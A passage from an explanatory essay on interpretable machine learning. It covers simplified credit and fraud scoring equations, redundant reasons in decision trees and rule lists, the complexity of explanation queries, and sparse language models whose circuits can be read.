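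They then simplified the shortened equation further. One version kept only the direction of each effect, by replacing every exponent with 1 or −1. Another turned each input into a yes-or-no condition worth one to five points, and a third simply counted how many conditions were met. They tested every version on four sets of financial data. The figures are areas under the precision–recall curve, for which 1 is perfect and the last row is what random guessing would achieve:

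| Version | Loan default | Account fraud | Credit default | Card fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equation | 0.886 | 0.647 | 0.380 | 0.677 |
| Fewer inputs | 0.885 | 0.647 | 0.377 | 0.675 |
| Directions only | 0.642 | 0.639 | 0.381 | 0.621 |
| Scorecard | 0.329 | 0.333 | 0.303 | 0.018 |
| Count of conditions | 0.300 | 0.291 | 0.334 | 0.017 |
| Random guessing | 0.101 | 0.094 | 0.221 | 0.002 |

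About seven inputs predicted loan defaults practically as well as 42. The scorecards did badly, partly because the researchers split every input at its median instead of looking for a good threshold, so a carefully built scorecard could do much better.

The short equation can be as accurate as the long one without being a faithful summary of it. For loans, the two equations rank about 8% of pairs of borrowers in opposite orders of risk. This matters if the lender uses the long equation to decide but shows customers the short one, because some customers will then get a wrong account of their own case. It doesn't matter if the lender uses the short equation to decide.

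The short version also makes it easier to see that the model is no use for deciding on new loan applications. Six of its seven inputs, such as the interest received so far, exist only after a loan has begun, and a reader could more easily miss this among 42 inputs.

Lumadjeng and colleagues also showed four of the shorter versions to 36 people. For every version, at least 92% of answers about the effect of a given condition were correct. People found the three simplified versions easier than the fourth, the equation with fewer inputs. Finance and risk professionals most often preferred the version with directions only, while AI researchers preferred points or counts. Nobody saw the full equation, so the study does not measure how much cutting it to seven inputs helped readers.

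### Why short trees and lists may still need explaining

A decision tree can be small enough to read and still give reasons that are longer than necessary. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a high income or no debts, and its tree tests income first, then debts if income is low. For an applicant with a low income and no debts, the path through the tree gives the reason for approval as "low income and no debts". But having no debts is enough by itself, and the path makes it look as if the low income helped.

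*No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) describes a published decision tree for noughts and crosses in which one path has five tests, although two of them guarantee the prediction. The number of redundant tests on a path can grow without limit. If a bank approved anyone who met at least one of 20 conditions, and its tree checked them in order, an applicant who met only the last condition would follow a path of 20 tests, although the last test alone would guarantee approval.

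Rule lists are harder because each rule applies only if the earlier ones do not. In the three-rule list for predicting arrests, a 22-year-old with five prior offences reaches the third rule, which predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three. The first two rules also predict an arrest, so having more than three prior offences is enough at any age. A reader might still include the person's age in the reason, since the first two rules mention it. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev show that with longer lists, a reader may also have to check rules after the one that applied. They conclude that people should use software to find the shorter reasons, even for models that count as interpretable.

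This criticism of reading reasons directly from a path is fair, but a longer reason is still correct. The software's answer follows logically from the model, so it avoids the faithfulness problem of methods such as SHAP. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev themselves consider ease of explanation a good reason to use trees and lists.

How easily a computer can answer such questions depends on the type of model. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared models with yes-or-no inputs. In this summary, "hard" means that no known method is fast for every large model:

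| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few inputs must change to alter the prediction? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Do these inputs guarantee the prediction? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| If some inputs are unknown, how many of the possible cases get a "yes"? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

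The third row is consistent with the claim that software can shorten a tree's reasons. A program can quickly drop tests from a path until it can't drop any more, but some other set of inputs might be smaller still, and finding the smallest set is hard. In a linear model, a program can find the smallest set by taking the inputs that contribute most until the others can no longer reverse the result.

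A computer can answer the question in the last row quickly for linear models whose weights are small whole numbers, so a scorecard is easier to analyse than a linear model with arbitrary weights. Barceló and colleagues do not present their measure as the right definition of interpretability. It describes how hard the questions are for a computer in the worst case, but a person can answer all four about a tree with three levels.

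### Large models with few connections

Sparsity can also make parts of a very large model readable. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Leo Gao reported training language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had few connections. For each of several simple tasks, the team then removed every part of the network that the task did not need, leaving what is called a circuit.

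One task was to close a quotation with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later step copies the type of mark to the end of the text. Removing the circuit's few connections stopped the model from doing the task. On average, circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

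The team also used a circuit to predict a failure. The circuit that sets the number of closing brackets for a list relies on an average over the earlier text. The researchers expected a long list to dilute this average and cause the model to fail, and it did.

Nobody has read one of these sparse models in full. Reading ten million weights at one per second would take almost four months without a break. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the team found it hard to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

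Physicists, too, can sometimes understand only part of an equation. Gambhir and colleagues mention predictions from the theory of quarks that include ten levels of corrections. The integrals in these predictions are almost impossible to calculate, but physicists can still identify how the result depends on the strength of the force between quarks.

The language model Steerling-8B has more than 33,000 concepts, and just reading their names, at ten seconds each, would take about 92 hours. A user can instead look at the ten largest contributions to a word's score and calculate the sum of the rest. But that sum can hide contributions that cancel out. If the ten largest add up to 4 points and the rest add up to 1, the rest could be a few small effects, or thousands of concepts that add 50 points and subtract 49.
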